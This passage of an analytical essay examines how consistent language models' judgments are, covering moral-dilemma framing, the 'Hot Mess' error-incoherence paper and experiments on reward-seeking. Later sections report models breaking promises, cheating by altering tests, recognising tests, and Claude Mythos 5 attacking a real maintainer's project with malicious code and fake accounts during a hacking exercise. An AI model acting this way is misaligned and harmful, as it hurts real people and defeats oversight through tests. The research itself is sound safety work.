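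A correlation of 0.87 means that ratings and free text put the dilemmas in a similar order, but the model could still be more willing to break rules in one format than in the other. A model's stance can also be stable but unusual. On one dilemma, set in Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash strongly favoured breaking the rule (+0.99), while the recent models averaged −0.67. Its written explanations supported its ratings, so it had not misread the scale.

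### "Should" and "should not"

Another way to reverse a question is to negate it. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, each followed by a statement to agree or disagree with. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery for his daughter and has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The statement was either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". Each model answered each version 30 times at temperature 0.7.

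Elkins and Chun count both agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not" as support for the action:

| Models | Support, "should" | Support, "should not" |
|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24% | 77% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 34% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 21% |

For the first row, where p₊ = 0.24 and p₋ = 0.77, Huang's arithmetic gives z = 0.01 and b = −0.53. The small models rejected about three quarters of the statements regardless of which side a statement took, so their answers don't show that they approved of robbery.

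Rejecting both statements can be coherent, since an action may be permissible without being required. Human coders found this view in only one of 198 responses. More often, the model seems to have mishandled the negation. Of 102 responses scored as supporting the action, 39 did not support it, and 25 of those argued against it. The prompt asked for the decision before the reasoning, so a model could disagree with "He should not rob the store" and then explain why robbery is wrong.

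Commercial models' answers swung much more on some dilemmas than their averages suggest. On the robbery dilemma, the US models' apparent support rose from 40 to 98 percent when the statement was worded negatively. These models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the problem was not limited to very small systems. Running some of the models at temperature 0 did not reduce the swings, which suggests that sampling noise isn't the main cause.

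Reasoning did help with negation. Elkins and Chun measure sensitivity as the gap between a model's highest and lowest rates of support across four framings, including two longer ones that also mention the goal. The gap was 0.47 for Grok 4.1 without reasoning and 0.20 for the reasoning version. Reasoning may make more difference here than in deciding who is to blame for a quarrel because working out what a negated sentence means is closer to a logic problem.

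### Can a model rank moral wrongs?

If a model judges wrong A worse than B and B worse than C, it should also judge A worse than C, a property called transitivity. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested this with short descriptions of wrongs, each violating one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. For each of the 21 pairs of principles, the model chose the worse wrong by answering "1" or "2".

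The researchers presented six sets of descriptions, from more to less severe, to five models. Each model saw each set in two orders, which gave 60 sets of choices. The researchers read the probabilities of "1" and "2" directly from the model, so sampling noise did not affect the results, but the models also could not reason before answering.

In 36 of the 60 sets (60 percent), a single ranking matched the option the model favoured in every pair. In just 8 sets (13 percent), the model favoured the higher-ranked wrong with a probability of at least 0.9 in every pair. Wasson and colleagues also tested whether a model might hold several rankings and draw one at random for each choice. If such a model picks A over B 90 percent of the time and B over C 90 percent of the time, it must pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time. Only 13 sets satisfied all such conditions.

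The 60 percent figure comes from a strict test, in which one inconsistent trio among 35 is enough to fail. If each of the 21 preferences were decided by coin toss, they would fit a single ranking only about once in 400 times (7! / 2<sup>21</sup>). The models' choices were therefore far more consistent than random ones would be.

Some of that structure may come from the order of the options rather than from moral judgment. If the principles always appear in one fixed order within the pairs, a model that always picks the first option will produce a perfectly consistent ranking, and reversing the pairs will reverse it. Grok 4.1 came close to this with one set of descriptions. Swapping the two options reversed 18 of the 21 pairs in its ranking and moved harm to physical care from worst to second least bad.

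Swapping the options changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons (87 percent). This measure is also strict, because even two adjacent items switching places counts as a change. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with no change in three of its six comparisons.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all twelve sets, four of the five models produced a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. Physical harm ranked as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad, which resembles the ranking most people give. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets. Wasson and colleagues call the averaged ranking an artifact.

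That goes too far for averaging over the two orders, which cancels the pull toward a position, just as Huang's z does, and may reveal a preference that the pull had obscured. Averaging over descriptions of different severity is harder to justify, since a model may reasonably rank mild and severe wrongs differently. Wasson and colleagues did both at once, so their result can't separate their effects. Human raters also judged the descriptions of physical harm more severe than those of disloyalty in every set, which could explain much of the shared ranking.

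### How steady are people?

People's moral judgments also depend on presentation, and expertise does not seem to prevent this. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups sets of moral scenarios in different orders. The order affected all three groups to a similar degree, and it even affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a second study (2015), making participants wait and encouraging them to think about other ways of describing the case did not reduce the effects.

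These results can't be compared directly with the figures for models. Schwitzgebel and Cushman varied which scenario came first, so people could adjust a later answer to fit an earlier one. Huang asked the models each question in a new conversation. Wasson and colleagues consider it unsettled whether such effects are larger in models than in people.

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), the source of most of Huang's dilemmas, offers a closer comparison. Its first study compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas, and its second added 490 participants. People often prefer a harm that comes from doing nothing to one that comes from acting, and the models showed this omission bias more strongly than the participants did.

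In the second study, Cheung and colleagues also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" in moral dilemmas, even when rephrasing the question made "no" stand for the opposite choice. The human participants had no such tendency. Huang's results suggest that the models' bias may since have changed, as some newer models, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, lean toward the affirmative answer when they reply with letters.

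## How much of model error is inconsistency, and does longer reasoning add to it?

If a model makes a mistake because it consistently leans toward "no", running it again won't help, but if its answers vary from run to run, another run might avoid the mistake. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a model's error comes from consistent bias and how much from inconsistency. The title comes from co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's earlier idea that more intelligent systems behave less as if they were pursuing a single goal.

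### Splitting the error in two

The researchers run one fixed model many times on the same question and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. In statistics, the formula usually compares many separately trained copies of a model, but here the variation comes only from running the same model again. The main measure is

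error-incoherence = total variance / total error

where both totals run over all the questions. It is 0 if the model repeats the same errors on every run, and close to 1 if nearly all the error comes from differences between runs.

For a question with four options, A to D, we can write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others. If A is correct, the correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). The error of a run is the squared distance between its answer and the correct one (the Brier score), which is 0 if the run is right and 2 if it is wrong.

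Two models that never get the question right can have the same error but different error-incoherence. If one always picks B, its average answer is (0, 1, 0, 0), its bias² is 2 and its variance is 0. If the other picks B, C and D equally often, its average answer is (0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓), its bias² is 1 + 3 × 1/9 = 1.33 and its variance is 0.67. Both have an error of 2. The table also includes a model that guesses and one that is usually right.

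| Answers over many runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C or D, equally often | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Any of the four, equally often | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A 90 percent of the time, otherwise B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

Error-incoherence is the ratio of variance to error. For a single question with only two possible outcomes, it equals the chance of the right outcome, so it is highest for a model that is nearly always right. If a model's code passes a software test 70 percent of the time, the error is 0.3, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the ratio is 0.7. Over many equally weighted tests, error-incoherence is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would have been a pass on another run.

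Low error-incoherence doesn't imply that the model is pursuing a wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues asked the commercial models for a probability for each option. A model that honestly reports 25 percent for each of the four options on every run has an error of 0.75, and all of it counts as bias.

The main multiple-choice results use a different score, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

error = D<sub>KL</sub>(y ‖ f̄) + average of D<sub>KL</sub>(f̄ ‖ f)

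Here y is the right answer, f is the set of probabilities from one run, and f̄ is their geometric mean over all runs, rescaled to add up to 1. The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. On this score, the model that scatters over B, C and D has an error-incoherence of about 0.63 instead of 0.33, if we replace zero probabilities with 10<sup>−12</sup> as the researchers do. How much of a model's error is inconsistency therefore depends on the score. Comparisons on the same score are more informative, and Hägele and colleagues found the same trends with both scores.

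### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

The experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. All date from 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced them. The tasks were graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 real software problems (SWE-bench Verified), and safety questions on topics such as self-preservation and accepting changes to one's training.

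Each model answered each question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, the 30 runs came from ten different sets of example questions in the prompt, with three samples for each set. The variance on those two tests therefore includes some effect of the choice of examples as well as of sampling.

Hägele and colleagues divided the questions into equal groups by the average length of a model's reasoning and calculated error-incoherence for each group. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length, and on SWE-bench with the number of actions. In the groups with the most reasoning, variance made up most of the error. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of different sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence at a given reasoning length, although the larger ones were more accurate. On SWE-bench, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose fastest.

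The researchers say this pattern holds across all tasks, but that is too strong for the safety questions. The multiple-choice results there are noisier, and the researchers left out the question sets without a noticeable trend. In the paper's most vivid example, Claude Sonnet 4 is asked about being disconnected and switches between two answers on almost every run. The researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the set.

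They also asked the safety questions without answer options. They converted each final answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how spread out the embeddings were. The spread generally grew with the length of the reasoning. This is weaker evidence about verdicts, because two answers can differ in wording or detail and still reach the same conclusion.

### Is length the cause?

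Models write more on hard questions, and their accuracy falls as the average length rises. Difficulty could therefore explain both the longer reasoning and the less consistent errors. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split each model's responses to each question at the median length and calculated error-incoherence separately for the shorter and longer halves. For SWE-bench, they split by number of actions instead.

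The longer halves had much higher error-incoherence on both GPQA and SWE-bench. Question difficulty can't explain this, since both halves contain the same questions. A higher failure rate can't explain it either, since accuracy was about the same in both.

This still doesn't show that writing more makes a model less consistent. Suppose a model remembers a formula immediately in half of its runs and applies it the same way each time, rightly on some questions and wrongly on others. In the other half, it can't recall the formula, so it tries several approaches and reaches various answers. The long responses will be less consistent, but only because the model was less certain from the start. The pattern may also come partly from the questions, since some may have one answer that takes only a few steps to reach and several others that take a longer argument to make plausible.

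A better test is to make the model reason more. Hägele and colleagues did this on GPQA using the companies' own settings, raising effort from low to high for OpenAI's models and the budget from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. The reduction was much smaller than the gap between the shorter and longer halves. The researchers suggest that a larger budget gives the model more chance to go back and correct itself, but the companies don't publish how these settings work.

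A cruder way to lengthen reasoning had the opposite effect. Ghosal and colleagues (2025), whose experiment Hägele and colleagues discuss, inserted the word "Wait" to keep models reasoning and found that the models' answers became more variable. The inserted word may push a model to abandon a sound answer, so the result may not apply when a model reasons longer on its own. Among the Qwen3 models, frequent use of "Wait" had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA but was associated with higher error-incoherence on MMLU.

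A model may become inconsistent because it loses track of important information during a long task. An online response, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, predicts that this accounts for most of the measured inconsistency. It separates such cases from those where the model never looked for the information, or had it and still chose badly. To test this, it proposes repeating the relevant information just before the decision and seeing whether the error disappears. Nobody has reported running this test on the failures in the hot mess paper. The explanation seems more plausible for SWE-bench, where an agent may take dozens of steps, than for a short science question.

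### Larger models

Hägele and colleagues studied the effect of size using Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They grouped 5,700 MMLU questions by difficulty, judged by how much the largest model wrote. Larger models were more accurate in every group. On the easy questions, error-incoherence fell as the models grew. On the hardest, it stayed level or rose, though the researchers call that trend noisy.

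Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rises because bias shrinks faster than variance. In an invented example, a model has a bias² of 0.20 and a variance of 0.20 on some hard questions. In a larger model, bias² falls by half to 0.10 and variance falls by 30 percent to 0.14. Error-incoherence rises from 0.50 to 0.58, but total error falls from 0.40 to 0.24. The larger model is also more consistent in absolute terms because its variance is lower.

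The results for other families are mixed. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence rose with size for Google's Gemma 3 but not for Meta's Llama 3. An online critique, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, notes that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in the four groups of easier questions. The "Hot Mess" abstract emphasizes that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings", which is true but gives little idea of how often the opposite happened.

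Errors in the answer key could contribute to the trend on easy questions. The calculation assumes the key is correct, so where the key is wrong, a model that reliably gives the true answer is scored as making a perfectly consistent mistake. As larger models make fewer real errors, these cases become a bigger share of the errors counted and lower error-incoherence.

One of the paper's two further lines of evidence on size comes from very small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, trained to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, which the researchers interpret as learning the right goal before learning to pursue it reliably. But these networks always chose the highest-scoring token, so the variance came from starting at 4,096 different points, not from repeating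 the same task. The critique adds that the smaller networks missed the target because they lacked the ability to reach it, not because they were aiming at something else.

The other is Sohl-Dickstein's earlier survey of 15 people. Some of them listed 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models. One group then ranked these by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence, meaning how well an entity's behaviour fits a single set of goals. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower on coherence. Coherence in this sense is different from giving the same wrong answer twice.

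### Averaging several responses

Averaging reduces variance but leaves bias alone. If a model combines E independent responses by averaging their probabilities, the variance is divided by E:

error-incoherence = (variance / E) / (bias² + variance / E)

For example, if bias² is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, a single response has an error of 0.4 and an error-incoherence of 0.75. Averaging ten responses reduces the error to 0.13 and the error-incoherence to 0.23. Averaging more responses can bring the error close to 0.1 but never below it.

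Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with o4-mini, using 320 responses to each GPQA question and averaging up to 32 at a time. As expected mathematically, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of responses averaged, and bias stayed the same. They note that averaging is often impractical for an agent, which usually can't undo an action and try again.

### Disputes over what the ratio means

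Error-incoherence is a ratio, so it doesn't show how large the errors are. In the critique's example, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of almost 1, although it makes hardly any errors. The critique uses this example to question whether a high ratio should reassure anyone about a model's goals. Hägele and colleagues reply, in the revised version of their blog post, that they care mainly about what errors look like, not how frequent they are. That is reasonable for describing errors, but estimating how much harm consistent errors could do also requires the size of the bias.

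The critique also says that the paper "basically assumes away" deceptive models, which hide their aims until they have a chance to act on them. One of the researchers answered that such a model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. But the bias would show up only if the model pursued its hidden aim during the test. If it gave the right answers whenever it was tested, its bias and variance would both be zero, like an honest model's.

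The paper itself limits its conclusion in a related way. It divides bias into two parts:

bias = (behaviour − training objective) + (training objective − intended objective)

A model's consistent error has two parts. The first is its average departure from what training rewarded, and the second is the gap between what training rewarded and what the developers wanted. Hägele and colleagues believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, which have clear right answers. They worry that where developers specify the objective badly, the second part would come to dominate as models improve, because better models follow the training objective more closely. Errors would then become more consistent as models become more capable.

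The original blog post made stronger claims than the paper. According to the critique, it had headings such as "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence", and much of its text appeared to be written by a language model. One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. They then revised the post to describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

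The revised version of *The Hot Mess of AI* also renames its measure "error-incoherence", while the abstract on the ICLR conference website still says "incoherence". Both versions predict that future AI systems will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. That prediction goes far beyond the evidence from multiple-choice questions and software tests. The finding that errors become less consistent as reasoning gets longer has much better support.

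### When reasoning strengthens a bias

Whether more reasoning makes a model more consistent seems to depend on the task. More reasoning effort made GPT-5.4 far more consistent on logic problems, but reasoning hardly changed how consistently older models judged everyday quarrels. In some economic choices, reasoning made models more sensitive to the order of the options.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked models to choose between two investment portfolios. One might offer an expected return of 5 percent with a standard deviation of 10 percent, and the other 12 percent with a standard deviation of 20 percent. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted the difference between the model's scores for the two answers:

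score of first option − score of second = α + κ × (V<sub>first</sub> − V<sub>second</sub>)

V is the portfolio's value to the model, which rises with the expected return and falls with risk. κ measures how strongly the model's choice depends on value, and α measures its bias toward the portfolio in the first position. If two portfolios are equally valuable, the model has an even chance of choosing either when α is 0, and about a 93 percent chance of choosing the first when α is 2.6.

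Most of the experiments required an immediate one-token answer. In another test, four small open models explained their reasoning before choosing. The last two columns of the table divide α by κ, which expresses the effect of position roughly as percentage points of expected return.

| Model | α, no reasoning | α, with reasoning | Worth in return, no reasoning | Worth in return, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
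| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 | 2.628 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.384 | 1.520 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.717 | 2.134 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.305 | −1.141 | 1.0 | −1.9 |

Reasoning strengthened the pull toward the first option in three models and reversed it in the fourth. It also made the models respond more strongly to value, so part of the rise in α could mean only that they chose more decisively. The last two columns adjust for this, and the pull of position still grew relative to that of value in all four models. Buchanan and Foster suggest the reasoning may create new path dependence or rationalize a preference for a position.

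The result for Qwen3 8B is the least certain. Without reasoning, its α was +0.30 on the main set of portfolio pairs but −0.97 on a random set, so changing the pairs alone can reverse the sign. Buchanan and Foster give no margins of error for the values with reasoning, and all four models are small, so the test is weak evidence about current commercial systems.

As with moral judgments, position bias matters most when the options are close. When seven open models answered without reasoning, position decided none of the 1,260 choices in which one portfolio was better in both return and risk. It decided 14 percent of choices that traded return against risk, and 42 percent of choices between portfolios of equal estimated value. An investor loses little when position decides between equally good portfolios, but the choice then reveals nothing about the model's preferences.

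Whether such a pull counts as bias or variance depends on how researchers run the test. Suppose a model always picks the first of four options. If the order stays fixed and the first option is wrong, the model gives the same wrong answer every time and its error-incoherence is 0. If the researchers shuffle the options before each run, its answers look like random guesses and its error-incoherence on the Brier score rises to 0.5, although the model follows the same rule.

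## Is an unstable verdict a sign of misalignment or only noise?

Suppose a model refuses the lock request in one conversation and explains the method in another. This inconsistency alone is weak evidence that the model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims or follows rules its developers didn't intend. At least five causes could produce the inconsistency.

The simplest explanation for an unstable verdict is sampling noise around a stable tendency. For example, a model may refuse a request nine times in ten, however people word it, and comply the other time because sampling happened to produce an unusual chain of thought.

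Response-form bias is a tendency to favor an answer because of the word or label used for it, its position, or because it is the affirmative option. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna tends to affirm whatever answer is proposed in a question.

The model may also have no settled view on a close case. Chance or a trivial edit can then tip the verdict either way.

Sometimes the wording of a prompt gives the model relevant information, as when a person mentions being locked out of their own flat. Researchers who overlook that information can mistake the model's proper response to it for path dependence.

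Finally, the model may follow a policy that depends on a cue, such as who is grading the response or whether the conversation looks like a test. It might refuse when it expects a safety grader and help when it doesn't. This is the most worrying explanation for anyone who relies on tests, because the model's behaviour in a test would then be a poor guide to how it behaves in ordinary use.

Three experiments help separate these explanations. Resampling runs the same prompt many times. Counterbalancing uses matched versions of the question that reverse the answer words, labels and order. Cue swapping replaces one cue and keeps everything else the same.

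| Explanation | Resampling | Counterbalanced wording | Swapped cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Some variation around a clear majority verdict | Same rates in every version | No change |
| Response-form bias | Often steady | Verdict follows the word, label or position | No change if the answer format stays the same |
| Close case | Verdicts split fairly evenly | Shifts in no consistent direction | Shifts in no consistent direction |
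| Information in the wording | Often steady within each version | Shift remains until both versions give the information | Change only if the cue bears on the right verdict |
| Cue-dependent policy | Often steady within each version | Shift remains as long as the cue does | Verdict follows the cue even where it is irrelevant |

An unstable verdict can have several causes at once, and it takes judgment to decide whether a cue is relevant information. A grader's presence shouldn't affect the answer to the lock request, but the verdict in a hacking exercise should depend on whether the target is a simulated machine or a stranger's computer. Researchers who swap a cue therefore need to decide beforehand how a well-behaved model would respond to it.

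### Two models with the same average

Consider two invented models that researchers test under ten framings of the same request. Model A misbehaves on 10 percent of runs under every framing. Model B always misbehaves under one framing and never under the other nine. If we count misbehaviour as 1 and good behaviour as 0, the variance splits into two parts:

total variance = average variance within framings + variance between the framings' averages

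| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour under nine of the framings | 10% | 0% |
| Misbehaviour under the tenth | 10% | 100% |
| Average misbehaviour | 10% | 10% |
| Variance within framings | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0 |
| Variance between framings | 0 | 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 |

Both models have a total variance of 0.09, but A's verdicts vary between runs of the same framing, while B's vary only from one framing to another. If researchers picked a framing at random for each run, both models would also have an error-incoherence of 0.9, so that measure would not distinguish them either.

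One run of each framing isn't enough to tell the models apart. Model B will misbehave exactly once in the ten runs, and model A has a 39 percent chance of doing the same. A second round helps a lot, because B will misbehave under the same framing again, while A has only about a 4 percent chance of misbehaving under that framing alone.

The average from the test predicts how often Model A will misbehave in real use, but not how often Model B will. A will misbehave about 10 percent of the time whatever framings people use, while B's rate depends entirely on how often they use the bad one. If 1 percent of real requests have that framing, B misbehaves 1 percent of the time, and if half do, it misbehaves half the time.

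Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a related distinction. It assesses "pervasive" misalignment separately from "context-dependent" misalignment, which model B's behavior resembles. It judges severe pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about to be very unlikely, but lists among its limitations that context-dependent forms may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

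A model's verdicts can vary between framings because it has a cue-dependent policy, because it favors certain forms of response, or because the wording carries information. Variance alone therefore doesn't prove a cue-dependent policy, and researchers still have to find out which feature of the framing changes the verdict.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's responses, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

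Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated misalignment from noise by changing what models believe about the grader. They avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt because models sometimes recognize this as a test. In one case, GPT-5.5 noticed that the grader's and user's preferences differed, took this as a sign of a test, and wrote the code the user would prefer.

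They therefore changed the belief through further training. For each version of the facts, a language model wrote about 4,600 fictional documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that describe what someone prefers. The documents never show an AI model acting on those preferences, so a model trained on them can't simply copy the behaviour.

The problem with their first attempts was that the wording itself gave the model information. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law prefers a certain coding style. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a helpful model might use a style that the grader rewards because it infers that users want it too.

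The solution was to put the grader in direct conflict with someone else. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants style f and users want the opposite, and a second copy learns the reverse. The researchers then compare how often each copy uses f:

gap = rate of f when the grader wants f and users don't − rate of f when users want f and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please on short programming tasks, but on the other three sets of tasks it failed to show the user-pleasing model favouring users over the grader.

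They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, a 2025 reasoning model, saved at different stages of a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish its work. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table gives the share of about 300 runs in which each copy broke its promise.

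| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Share of variance due to the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 3% |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 61% |

The last column applies the formula for models A and B to these results, with the two beliefs in place of framings. For the late version, the average rate is 48 percent, so the total variance is 0.48 × 0.52 = 0.250. Each belief moves the rate 39 points from that average, so the variance between beliefs is 0.39² = 0.152. Most of the late version's variation therefore comes from the belief, as with model B, while the early version varies mainly from run to run, as with model A.

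The late version did not have a general preference for breaking promises. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91 percent of the time, even though the documents described leaders who wanted the task finished. A second task, about falsifying reports, showed a similar difference between the early and late versions.

Højmark and colleagues also measured neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 sets of tasks. The grader's influence on these choices grew over the training run. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and the leadership. A general improvement in absorbing documents should have affected all of these conflicts, so it can't easily explain the grader's growing influence.

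The effect was larger in models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on programming tasks until it learned to pass by altering the tests. The average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, learning to cheat raised the gap from 2 points to 15.

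This is good evidence that a policy can depend on a cue, but it comes from a single training run of an older model, which OpenAI had not yet trained for safety. The tasks were mostly short. The documents about honesty described situations much like the test, so the effect may be weaker elsewhere. The two beliefs belong to separately trained copies, which may differ in unintended ways. The measure also can't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else.

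### Telling a model that its target is real

A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it had access to the real internet and ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

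In the worst of these runs, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The model had described the people it targeted as "personas", so an obvious explanation is that it thought they were part of the simulation.

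Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation by replaying the run from just before the model submitted the code. They gave the model a summary of its earlier work, as developers often do in long tasks, and added clarifications suggesting or stating that the internet was real and that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. A simulator with no internet access supplied the results of the model's actions. The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16.

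The clarifications did not lower the attack rate. Even with all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack or prepared a further one in all 25 replays. But when the researchers asked it directly, about four clarifications were enough for it to say more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to 3 of 25, though with so few replays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent.

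In this swapped-cue experiment, the cue should have changed the verdict but didn't. The model's claim that its target was simulated therefore doesn't seem to explain why it continued the attack. The prohibition did have a large effect, as one would expect of a model that responds to instructions, although 3 attacks in 25 is poor compliance with an explicit order.

The replays also can't show how often Mythos 5 would attack in the original exercise, because they start late in one run, after it had already chosen its target and planned the attack. Only 9 of the 43 full runs contained any unsanctioned action. The choice seems to have varied early in the exercise and to have been very stable by the point where the replays start.

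Järviniemi and colleagues also found 15 kinds of invalid argument in the reasons Mythos 5 gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. The most common, in 90 percent of responses, was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, even though many human programmers also use such assistants. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers interpret this as "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours conclusions that would let it finish its task.

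The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it appears. The maintainer was real, so the researchers were less likely to see a poor argument for that correct conclusion as clearly invalid. A fairer test would also include cases where the maintainer is simulated. The comparison between models is more persuasive, because Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models in the same situation.

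### Wrong values or a failure to act on them?

Mythos 5 could say that an attack would harm someone and still carry it out. Five other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also often attacked in situations where they said that an attack would harm real people. Of the seven models compared, only Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. The size of the gap between words and actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

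One possible reading is that these models have acceptable values and fail to act on them. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, set out to measure that kind of failure. They define rational value risk as

risk = expected utility of rational reasoning − expected utility of the model's actual responses

Utility is a score from 0 to 1 for how good a response is according to a given set of values. If those are the values the model learned, a positive risk should mean that the model falls short of its own standards.

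The way Qian and He measure the risk doesn't support that interpretation. On mathematics and programming problems, they give a right answer a utility of 1 and a wrong answer 0, and they assume that rational reasoning always gets the right answer. The formula then reduces to

risk = 1 − accuracy

which is the ordinary error rate. Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, has a risk of 0.042 on grade-school problems and 0.885 on competition problems. Qian and He conclude that its reasoning becomes less rational as tasks get harder, but it may simply be unable to solve the harder problems. A model that tries its best and fails on 10 percent of problems would have the same risk as one that deliberately gives wrong answers to 10 percent.

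For chat tasks, which have no single right answer, responses from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, stand in for rational reasoning. The gap therefore includes any difference in ability between the two models. It also depends heavily on the judge. On one set of tasks, Llama 3.1 8B had a risk of 0.402 when another DeepSeek model judged the responses and 0.122 when it judged them itself. Qwen2.5-72B, which also judged the responses itself, had a risk of −0.002. A negative risk means the stand-in did worse than the model, which a truly rational reasoner could never do, but this value is within the margin of error of zero.

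The formal definition has a similar problem. It compares the model with the best version that any setting of its parameters could produce, so a model that learned the wrong values would also fall short. Qian and He's measure can't distinguish a model with the wrong values from one that fails to act on the right ones.

When they took the most common of 32 answers instead of 2, Llama 3.1 8B's error rate on a set of mathematics problems fell from 45 to 21 percent. So many of its errors must have been noise around a tendency to answer correctly.

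The AISI replays come closer to drawing the distinction that Qian and He want, because they compare a model's judgment of an action with what it does in the same situation. But a model that recognizes harm when asked about it may still give little weight to avoiding harm when it is trying to finish a task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they had no access to the training data needed to test this.

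### Does the model behave better because it is a test?

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a stated target and some tempting targets outside the rules. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
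| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
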